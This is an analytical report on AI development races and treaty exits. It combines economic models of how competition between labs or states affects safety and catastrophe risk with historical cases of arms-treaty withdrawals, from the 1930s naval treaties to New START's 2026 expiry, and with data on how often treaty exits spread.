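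The Armstrong model exaggerates the danger a counter-sprint adds in one respect. In the model, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and never causes a disaster. Real developers make mistakes even without a rival, and a first mover that expects others to follow may hurry from the start. The model's assumption that every precaution slows a team down is also doubtful. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, suggested that systems would need some kinds of safety to be effective at all.

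### What makes a racing lab hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), AI labs choose how fast to go, whereas teams in the Armstrong model choose how careful to be. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to safety research. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each level of capability. Any lab's system can cause a catastrophe, which wipes out every lab's future profits.

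Gan asked how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it, and called this amount the hurdle. Labs under a common rule, which sets one speed for all of them, have only one reason to hurry, which is that later profits are worth less. Gan put that at r = 0.25% a month. A lab that is racing has two more reasons. It counts only the damage to its own prospects, which with N equal labs is 1/N of the damage that its speed does to all of them. It also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Together these give

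hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. With three labs, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting supplies 0.25 points of this, the damage that each lab ignores supplies 0.5, and the contest for the prize supplies 7.5. The whole is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

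The starting figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three companies going at full speed take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumed that such companies put half their compute into capability research, then chose κ so that racing labs would do exactly that. The contest's large share of the hurdle is therefore partly built in, since it has to account for whatever the other two reasons leave unexplained. With those settings the model gives:

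| Situation | Compute for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The formula gives a lone lab the same hurdle as labs under a common rule, so its chance of catastrophe would also be about 6%. A second lab raises that to 53%, a third to 75% and a fourth to 81%. If states behaved like these labs, the first state to sprint in response would do far more harm than any later one, and a long chain of exits would be only somewhat worse than a short one. These figures rest on the assumption that adding a lab does not in itself make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. When Gan instead assumed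 that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, each could slow down as more joined, but the total risk still rose in every case up to five labs.

Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If labs first had to count all the damage from their own research, removing the prize would close only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the prize and the ignored damage multiply each other's effects. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If that chance is below about 12%, discounting and the ignored damage would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest.

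One lab's restraint helps, though much less than a common rule. If one of three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement all three could achieve together. Similarly, a capable state that stayed out of a race between two others would lower the danger somewhat, but it would suffer the consequences of losing.

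Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord, the six companies' voluntary pledge of controls and audits. The accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed, so in the model it does not slow the race, but it could still reduce risk by making labs work harder on safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%. Gan did not measure how well the audits work. The result suggests that if a treaty's compute cap ended, its safety standards would still be worth keeping, though the parties would lose part of the benefit by going faster.

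These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The scenario assumes that the labs are identical, that each keeps one pace throughout, and that each considers only its own losses.

### More racers without more effort

Each lab that joins Gan's race brings its own computers, so the number of racers and the total effort rise together. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues separated the two by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm then devotes a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety, so the race gets faster and AGI is more likely to bring disaster. Fragmentation is therefore harmful even if total resources don't grow. Something like this would happen if treaty members had pooled their research in one joint project and an exit split it into rival national projects.

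Firms with more resources always reach AGI sooner, but whether they reach it more dangerously depends on the number of firms. According to a summary of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and caution. Cutting off chips to punish a state for leaving the treaty would slow that state down, but in a race between two states it might also leave the weaker one with too few resources for safety.

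The economists also found that when one firm credibly restrains itself, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when N labs are nearly level, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. That multiple is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. With two labs, any prize is therefore large enough, and restraint by one always slows the other. As the number of labs grows, restraint by one is more likely to make the others speed up.

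### Close rivals and distant ones

Economists studied races for patents long before anyone modelled AI races. A simple contest shows how number, closeness and effort come apart. Let racers buy lottery tickets for a prize, with each racer's chance equal to its share of the tickets. If each buys the number that is best given what the others buy, they spend these percentages of the prize's value:

| Racers | Each spends | Total |
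|---|---|---|
| Two equals | 25% | 50% |
| Three equals | 22% | 67% |
| Five equals | 16% | 80% |
| Two, one getting three tickets for the price of one | 19% | 38% |
| Two, one getting nine tickets for the price of one | 9% | 18% |

More racers means less effort from each but more in total. A wider gap means less effort from both.

In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm makes a single investment at the start. When there are more rivals, each firm invests less, but the invention arrives sooner. In 1980 Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption and had firms keep spending until one of them wins. In their model, each firm spends more when it has more rivals. A sprint in AI has both kinds of cost, because a state builds data centres in advance and pays for electricity and staff as it goes.

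Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed in 1983 that even a tiny head start can make a rival drop out if the rival can see that it will never get in front. If it might leapfrog the leader, for example because the leader would be slow to notice its progress, it keeps competing. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, which adds chance to each step, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly found that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all AGI contest where racers must invest to compete. In the lottery model, likewise, a third racer buys no tickets if each one costs it more than twice what two equal leaders pay.

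In the patent models, close rivals try harder, and distant ones tend to give up unless they can leapfrog the leader. How far this carries over to AI depends partly on whether a new algorithm or a stolen model could put a laggard ahead. As Fudenberg and Koh pointed out, the patent models also leave out any disaster that would hurt all the racers, so they can predict how hard rivals will try but not how reckless they will be.

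A state that is behind but has not given up may take the most risk in a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly choose between using a technology now and waiting to learn how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners because it is unlikely to win by being careful. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a smaller gap always makes the leader less careful.

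The size of the gap may also affect whether the racers can make a new agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap.

### When danger slows the racers

Safety does not have to get worse when states sprint in parallel. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far the leading firm has gone past the safety line. When the hazard is high enough, a leader at the line does better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never slows, because escaping the danger immediately is worth more than the ground it loses. The rival adds no risk by racing behind the leader until it draws level. Faster safety research and more patient firms make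 this restraint easier to sustain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high danger leads the leader to slow down, which makes it safer because nobody else is near the dangerous zone. *The Suicide Region*, by Tan, reaches the opposite result from equally high danger. Investment theory normally predicts that people will delay when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic. Tan explains this puzzle by arguing that the risk of a shared disaster drops out of each state's decision, since waiting gives no protection from a rival's system. High danger therefore slows a race when one state controls most of the danger, but has much less effect when another state is about to create the same danger.

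The danger of a race also depends on whether a loser can cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's, as they would if both sides ran risky tests along the way. With enmity at 0.9, states that know nothing about their capabilities choose only 55% as much safety when both sides' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the protection. If a follower's experiments could escape its control, a counter-sprint would add danger directly. If only the most advanced system could do serious harm, a distant follower would add danger only by making the leader hurry.

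All of this assumes that labs can use extra time to make AI safer. Gan tested what happens if they cannot, by setting the rate of safety learning to zero. Delay then only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. A shorter lead would do little harm, because the leader could not have used the extra months to improve safety.

The risks competitors take depend partly on how decisive a small lead is. *Competitively Irresponsible*, a 2025 working paper, argues that a high degree of recklessness is a robust result when a technology might "blow up" but gives a very effective competitive advantage. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states become less reckless as a lead becomes less decisive, and both choose maximum safety when the outcome depends almost entirely on luck. Governments that believed a few months' lead in AI would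 bring permanent dominance would therefore run a more dangerous race than governments that expected the lead to change hands, even if their programmes were identical.

A leader can use its lead to be cautious only if it knows that it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited the missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders boasted of mass production and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far in front. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned that it was ahead, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

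## Great-power arms treaties: who followed and who built

When great powers ended agreements on warships, nuclear tests and missiles, other governments had to choose between matching them and holding back. Five such endings between 1936 and 2026 bear on an AI exit. For each, it matters whether the other side left too, whether it built what the agreement had limited, how long that took, and whether the build-up had begun before the exit. If both sides were already building, the exit did not start the race.

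### The naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It set American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and the five powers agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. A 1930 treaty extended this pause to the end of 1936 for the three largest navies and limited their smaller warships.

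Japan's navy resented the ratio. In 1934 talks, Japanese diplomats demanded equality with Britain and the United States. When they failed to get it, Japan gave two years' notice on 29 December that it would end the Washington treaty. Under the treaty, one party's notice ended the limits for all five, so the other four did not have to decide whether to leave too.

In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a replacement treaty in London. It dropped the ratios and the limits on total tonnage but still limited the size of each ship, with battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns now at 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the conference in January, so the treaty included two clauses for relaxing the limits. The first raised the gun limit to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers refused the 14-inch limit by April 1937. The second, which became known as the escalator clause,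 let members exceed the treaty's limits, after consulting one another, if a state outside the treaty built ships above them.

The members ended up using both. When Japan refused the 14-inch limit, the United States redesigned its new North Carolina class of battleships for 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and had to keep them. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to tell them, so they invoked the escalator clause in March and settled on a new limit of 45,000 tons in June. The clause kept their response in proportion to what they believed about Japan's ships, but they underestimated those ships. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

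Even so, Japan gained no head start in new battleships. Britain began two on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so, and three more later that year. The United States began the *North Carolina* on 27 October 1937, eight days before Japan began the *Yamato*, and put it into service in April 1941, eight months before the *Yamato* was ready. The two-year notice period had given the other navies time to prepare designs, and battleships took so long to build that starting a few weeks later made little difference.

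Some of the building had begun before Japan gave notice. In March 1934, nine months earlier, the US Congress had authorised enough new ships to bring the fleet up to its treaty limits. Japan was already building cruisers that could later take larger guns than the 1930 treaty allowed for their class. Britain was also building in response to Germany, which began to rearm openly in 1935. It would probably have built battleships once the building pause ended, whatever Japan had done.

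In the longer run, the United States outbuilt Japan, which had left the treaty first. Congress enlarged the fleet by about a fifth in 1938 and by about 70% more in 1940, after Germany defeated France. Japanese planners expected their navy to have about 70% of American strength in late 1941 but only about 30% by 1944, half of what the treaty had allowed. American industry could build much faster than Japan's. The forecast gave Japan's leaders a reason to fight before the ratio worsened, and they attacked in December 1941. A state that gains an advantage by leaving a treaty may use it if it expects a rival to overtake it soon.

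### The nuclear test moratorium

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each government declared that it would not test, but they signed no agreement and set no inspections or notice period. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume but would give warning first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

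France, which had not joined the testing moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The three states that had joined kept to it for another eighteen months, although Soviet officials later gave the French tests as one of their reasons for ending it. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it did so on 1 September. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July, so they had about seven weeks to prepare in secret.

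The American government first tried to bargain. On 3 September President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere that would need no inspectors. Two days later, after more Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered American testing to resume underground, and the first test took place on 15 September. The usual counts of the two countries' tests are:

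| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

The United States could resume testing within two weeks of the Soviet Union because it had a working test site in Nevada and devices ready to explode there. Its atmospheric tests, which needed ships, aircraft and instruments in the Pacific, did not begin until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption. By then the Soviet Union had exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons.

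In March 1962 Kennedy told Americans that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and that he would not offer another moratorium without inspections. A lasting agreement came in August 1963, when the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In case this agreement also broke down, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on the United States continuing to test underground, maintaining its weapons laboratories, staying ready to resume atmospheric tests and improving its ability to detect other countries' tests.

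This is the clearest case of one state's exit setting off another's. The American tests were a direct response to the Soviet ones, and the United States had no large series about to begin. Cooperation also recovered fastest in this case, with the treaty coming less than two years after the first Soviet explosion. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public fear of radioactive fallout both pushed the governments towards agreement. The two test series may also have helped, because by then each side had learned much of what it wanted to know from open-air testing.

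### The ABM Treaty and START II

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. The idea was that a country without such a defence would not dare to strike first. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave, saying the country needed protection against attacks by terrorists or states such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

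The US exit from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. A day later, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The Russian parliament had approved START II in 2000 on the understanding that Russia could withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty, an early example of a state announcing in advance what would trigger its exit. The threat did not deter the United States, perhaps because START II had never come into force and Russia was threatening to give up limits that neither side yet had.

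No rapid race followed the American exit. The American and Russian arsenals shrank for more than fifteen years, although critics had expected the exit to make them grow. In May 2002, before the exit took effect, Bush and Putin signed a treaty to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The 2010 New START treaty lowered the limit to 1,550, and both countries had met it by February 2018.

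Russia did respond, but slowly. Around 2010 it began to field the Yars, a new land-based missile with several warheads, which START II would have forbidden. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of unusual weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as Russia's answer to the American exit. One of them, the Avangard glide vehicle, entered service in December 2019, seventeen and a half years after the ABM Treaty ended. Another, the heavy Sarmat missile, was due in 2018, but its flight in May 2026 was its first known success since April 2022, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

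Putin had reasons to blame Washington for weapons that Russia might have wanted anyway. Soviet engineers had worked on gliding warheads in the 1980s, long before the exit. Kristensen and colleagues saw several motives behind Russia's nuclear modernisation, including parity with the United States, national prestige and the weakness of its conventional forces. They also cited a long-held Russian belief that American defences could one day undermine the country's ability to retaliate.

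Russia also had years to respond to any missile defenses the United States might build next, because its existing forces were enough to overwhelm those already built. The United States put its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and had 44 of them, in Alaska and California, by the end of 2017. If each had destroyed one warhead, they would have stopped less than 3% of the 1,550 that Russia could deploy.

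### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In this case, building came before the American withdrawal. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. Kristensen and colleagues wrote that this dispute contributed to the withdrawal. They also reported that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had used the missile there.

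President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He cited Russia's violation and also China, which was not a party and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The United States suspended its obligations at the start of February 2019, Russia did the same a day later, and the treaty ended for both on 2 August.

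The American military tested a ground-launched Tomahawk cruise missile 16 days after the exit. It could move so fast because the Tomahawk was an old naval missile and the launcher was adapted from a naval one. Fielding a usable weapon took far longer. The Army received its first battery of a new launcher, called Typhon, at the end of 2022 and first sent one abroad, to the Philippines, in April 2024, more than four and a half years after the exit.

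In February 2019 Putin said Russia would develop new intermediate-range missiles but would not deploy them in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officials said it was based on the RS-26, which Russia had been testing years before the treaty ended. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry declared this restraint over, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

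The declared restraint therefore formally lasted six and a half years, but it ended sooner in practice. Both countries now have missiles that the treaty banned, but it is hard to call Russia's missiles a response to the American exit, because the first of them caused that exit. A state that leaves an agreement because it believes another party is cheating is a follower, but it looks like the first mover if the count starts from the date of its exit.

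### New START after February 2026

Neither the United States nor Russia withdrew from New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers and allowed a single five-year extension. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two governments agreed on the extension in February 2021, Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, and in September 2025 it proposed that both keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but the United States sent no answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. An American official then rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal", Kristensen and colleagues reported.

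There may have been an informal understanding. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a press report that American and Russian envoys had shaken hands on staying within the limits for six months. Lewis pointed out that without inspections or agreed definitions, each side could do more or less as it liked. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, an article for Antiwar.com, DeCamp (2026) reported that American officials denied any such agreement existed.

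Both countries could deploy many more warheads without making any, by moving them from their large reserves onto missiles and bombers, which analysts call uploading. *Life after New START*, on the blog russianforces, put the American potential at about 3,500 deployed warheads, up from 1,550. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%. They thought it could arm bombers within hours or days and fully load its submarines in months, but that changing the warheads on every land-based missile could take several years. Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told a Senate committee two days before the treaty expired that Russia could sprint ahead in a race to upload.

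By autumn there was no public evidence that either side had done it. DeCamp wrote on 29 September 2026 that neither country had shown any sign of deploying extra warheads or launchers. The evidence about particular American weapons mostly agrees:

- **Land-based missiles.** After the treaty expired, each of the 400 Minuteman III missiles still carried a single warhead, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The Air Force said that it was ready to add more if it received the order.
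- **Bombers.** The treaty had left 30 of the 76 B-52s without the ability to carry nuclear weapons. The Air Force said that it could restore this too, but had not been told to.
- **Submarines.** The Navy had closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class boats, 56 in all. In March the head of US Strategic Command still counted 20 tubes a boat, as Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026) reports, and so did a naval officer, Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, in October.

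One report conflicts with this. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026), a short news item from five days after the expiry, stated that the Navy had begun to put more missiles on some submarines. It may have described a plan as if it had already been carried out. Congress had set aside $62 million to reopen the closed tubes, and *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of expert interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations, listed reopening them among the military's likely first moves, to be done as each submarine returned from patrol. The later counts of 20 tubes suggest the reopening had made little progress.

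The best evidence for Russia is an estimate. Kristensen and colleagues put about 1,596 warheads on Russian missiles in March 2026 and another 200 at bomber bases. They judged that Russia appeared to remain below the treaty's limits, even though their missile figure alone is slightly above the limit of 1,550 warheads. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gave US figures for a month earlier of about 1,370 on missiles and 300 at bomber bases. Such estimates could reveal a build-up of several hundred warheads but not one of fifty. Outsiders also cannot easily see how many warheads are inside a missile. Lewis expected the number on American submarines to rise gradually without the Russians knowing.

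Russian officials seem to have read the situation similarly. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said that Washington was not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to upload warheads and convert some aircraft, the Russian state broadcaster reported (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks" in a declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The declaration contains no limits on weapons, and the three leaders announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

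Ten months is a short test, particularly for land-based missiles, but long enough for bombers and some submarines. The two rivals could have started racing within weeks but apparently chose not to, partly because of cost. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs in the New START negotiations, told CFR that the Pentagon would not want anything to compete with the replacement of its ageing missiles, submarines and bombers. The experts there still expected both sides to load a modest number of extra warheads over the coming years.

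If that happens, the former parties will only partly be responding to each other. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that the United States should add warheads because China's growing arsenal gives it more targets. China was never bound by New START. Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, doubted that this would help, since Russia and China could add warheads too and leave the United States with the same problem.

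### The chain reaction that critics feared in 2018

When Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, critics warned that its end would bring down other treaties and start a new arms race. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had signed the treaty for the Soviet Union, wrote in October 2018 that a new arms race had been announced. Eight years later, all the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear forces have ended, but the order of events only partly fits the warning.

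The most direct prediction was that New START would be the next treaty to end. It was due to expire in February 2021, eighteen months after the INF Treaty ended, and the Trump administration had let the talks on extending it drag on. A new president took office in January 2021, and the two governments extended the treaty within two weeks. The later damage to New START came mainly from the war in Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation a year after its full-scale invasion, and according to CFR, Russia's conduct contributed directly to the way the treaty ended. The treaty allowed only one extension, so it would have expired in 2026 in any case. The INF exit may have made a successor harder to negotiate, but the war would have done so without it.

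Others trace the decline further back. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2026) argued that arms control was already eroding when the parties signed New START in 2010, and partly blamed the American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002. If that is right, each exit weakened the habit of making such agreements, and the damage took decades to show. Such a slow effect is hard to test. In 2018, Putin could cite the ABM exit to justify new weapons whether or not it had caused them, and every later treaty had its own problems.

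The missile race has come closer to what the critics predicted. The United States and Russia have both developed and deployed intermediate-range missiles since 2019, and Russia has fired them in war. But Russia had broken the ban before 2014, and China, which the ban did not bind, was building such missiles throughout. The exit removed a legal obstacle for the United States and gave Russia an excuse, but all three countries' motives predated it. The American missiles also took nearly five years to arrive, which is slower than "chain reaction" suggests.

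### Comparing the five cases

| Agreement | Did the other side leave? | Did it build? | How long did that take? | Was it under way before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties (ended 1936) | Ended for all; three powers agreed on looser limits | Yes | New battleships begun in 1937, in service from late 1940 | Partly |
| Test moratorium (1961) | Yes | Yes | Two weeks underground, eight months in the atmosphere | No; the Soviet side had prepared in secret |
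| ABM Treaty (2002) | Ended for both; Russia also renounced START II | Yes, slowly | About 8 years for Yars, 17 for Avangard | Partly |
| INF Treaty (2019) | Ended for both | Yes | Russia's 9M729 came before the exit; Oreshnik 5 years after | Yes |
| New START (2026) | Expired for both | No sign by autumn 2026 | Not applicable | Modernisation, but not extra warheads |

In four of the five cases, the agreement legally ended for everyone at once, so the other side did not have to decide whether to leave. Governments made a real choice about whether to follow only three times, and they followed twice. The United States did so in 1961, and Russia gave up START II in 2002. In 1936, Britain, the United States and France instead agreed to new limits that they could set aside if Japan exceeded them. Three decisions are too few to estimate how often governments follow an exit.

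The follower built in four cases, but took anywhere from two weeks to seventeen years to do so. The time depended partly on what each had ready. Explosive devices and a test site allowed a quick response in 1961, whereas a new battleship or missile took years to design and build. But readiness was not enough by itself. In 2026 the United States and Russia had thousands of warheads in storage and bombers that could be loaded with them within days, and there is no sign that either country loaded them.

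The cases also differ in what the departing state did next. In 1961 the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in four months, and American leaders feared that it would learn things they did not know. After leaving the ABM treaty in 2002, the United States built a few dozen interceptors that could not have stopped a Russian attack. In 2026 neither side made a visible move, so neither had anything to respond to. In these cases, states seem to have responded more to what a rival built or tested than to its legal exit. If a state left an AI treaty in protest but started no large training run, the others might react as Russia did to the ABM exit. If it immediately began developing AI as fast as it could, 1961 would be the closer precedent.

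This evidence comes from a small and unrepresentative sample. Washington and Moscow were the main parties in four of the cases, and their leaders knew the earlier cases and drew lessons from them. The table also includes only agreements that ended, so it omits those that survived because a party considered leaving and decided to stay.

### How an AI exit would differ

The clearest difference between these treaties and an AI treaty is time. A battleship took about four years to build, and a new missile has often taken ten or more, so a government could watch a rival for a year and lose little by waiting. If a party to an AI treaty could pass its compute cap within days, the other parties would have to decide within weeks whether to follow, much as Kennedy did, and with less time to find out what the leaver was building. A notice period would therefore be more useful for its length. Two years'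 notice was half the time it took to build a battleship, but six months' notice would be longer than many large training runs, so a follower that gave notice promptly could plan its own run before the leaver was free to start.

A small lead has also mattered much less in missiles than it might in AI. If, to use invented figures, a tenth of a state's 1,550 warheads would survive a surprise attack, it could retaliate with 155. If its rival's extra missiles halved that share, it would still have about 78, enough to destroy the largest cities of any country. This is why Russia could take its time after 2002. If Aschenbrenner is right that a follower a few months behind in AI might never catch up, a capable party would have a stronger reason to match an exit than any government in the table had. If he is wrong, and AI capability spreads quickly or brings only gradual advantages, the ABM case becomes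 a better guide. These treaties can't show how quickly followers catch up in AI, which has to be measured.

The historical cases also have no good equivalent of the danger that a developer in a hurry loses control of the AI system it is building. In October 1960, Soviet officials rushed to launch a new missile before the anniversary of the revolution and kept technicians working around the fuelled rocket. It exploded and killed about a hundred people, including the commander of the country's missile forces, but the damage was confined to the launch site. More missiles may have made nuclear war more likely or more destructive, but a badly tested missile was mainly a danger to its own crew. Cases like these can therefore be used to study whether rivals build, but they offer almost no evidence about what would happen if AI developers left less time for safety work.

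Nuclear fallout was the closest thing to a shared hazard in these cases. Every atmospheric test spread radioactive material across borders, so each additional tester added to everyone's exposure, much as a second state racing to develop AI might add to the risk of an AI disaster. Kennedy disliked the fallout and delayed atmospheric testing for months, but the United States matched the Soviet tests in 1962 because he judged falling behind to be worse. The harm from fallout was small and gradual compared with the catastrophes that AI researchers discuss, so his choice is only weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought a second state in the race might cause a disaster on its own.

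Kennedy complained that scientists sat idle during the moratorium, when weapons laboratories had little use for their skills. Under a compute cap, AI companies would still train and sell smaller models, which would keep their engineers and data centres busy. Every capable party could then follow an exit quickly. That might deter the first state from leaving, but it would also shorten the time available to persuade it to return. A treaty that halted research or removed the chips would slow the followers, but it would also slow the first state to leave, unless that state had gained an advantage by quietly preparing beforehand, as the Soviet Union did in the summer of 1961.

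## Treaties with many members: how often exit spreads

Treaties with many members usually survive one member's exit, so they show better than most of the great-power agreements whether other governments follow. States have left international organisations and treaties hundreds of times over the past century, often enough for political scientists to look for statistical patterns. Few of those exits concerned weapons, so the arms treaties that have lost members are a useful check on those patterns.

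### How often states leave, and how often others follow

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals by states from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, based mainly on news reports. That is three or four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen. The count includes only organisations that are based on a treaty and have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Governments threaten to leave far more often, but by one estimate they carry out only about one threat in ten.

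Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas seem to have given opposite answers on whether withdrawals spread. In 2019 they found that contagion was one of the main drivers of withdrawal, along with a widening gap between what a state wants and what its fellow members want. They repeated this in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024). In the 2026 brief, however, they wrote that one state's exit does not usually prompt others and that the vast majority of exits are one-offs.

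One exit can make others much more likely and still usually be followed by none, because withdrawal is so rare. In the 2024 data, only about one organisation in seventy had a member announce its withdrawal in any given year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty has 100 members and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving in a year. If one exit tripled that chance for the other 99, a statistician with enough data would find strong contagion, but there would be a 74% chance that nobody else left in the following year.

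The brief's main exception to its rule is that states become more likely to leave after an economically or politically powerful member does. Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight states had followed by 2017: New Zealand and seven members of the European Union, among them France, Greece and Portugal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas called this a virtual domino effect. They suggested that such effects may arise because a big contributor's exit reduces the benefits for the remaining members or makes it harder for them to work together. But they allowed that states leaving at around the same time may instead share a grievance. Greece and Portugal were cutting public spending in those years and might have left anyway. Even if all eight exits were responses to Britain's, they took five years, and the organisation kept more than 160 members.

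Most of the other clusters in the data have a visible outside cause. Withdrawals peaked between 1935 and 1940, when the Axis powers and several other European and Latin American countries left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. They peaked again between 1949 and 1952, when the Soviet Union and seven Eastern European states left bodies such as the World Health Organization. Moscow probably decided several of those exits, so counting the eight states as making separate choices would exaggerate how far exit spread. The states that left the International Whaling Commission over whaling were reacting to its 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling rather than to each other's exits. Canada left in 1982, Iceland in 1992 and Japan in 2018, after long attempts to get the moratorium lifted.

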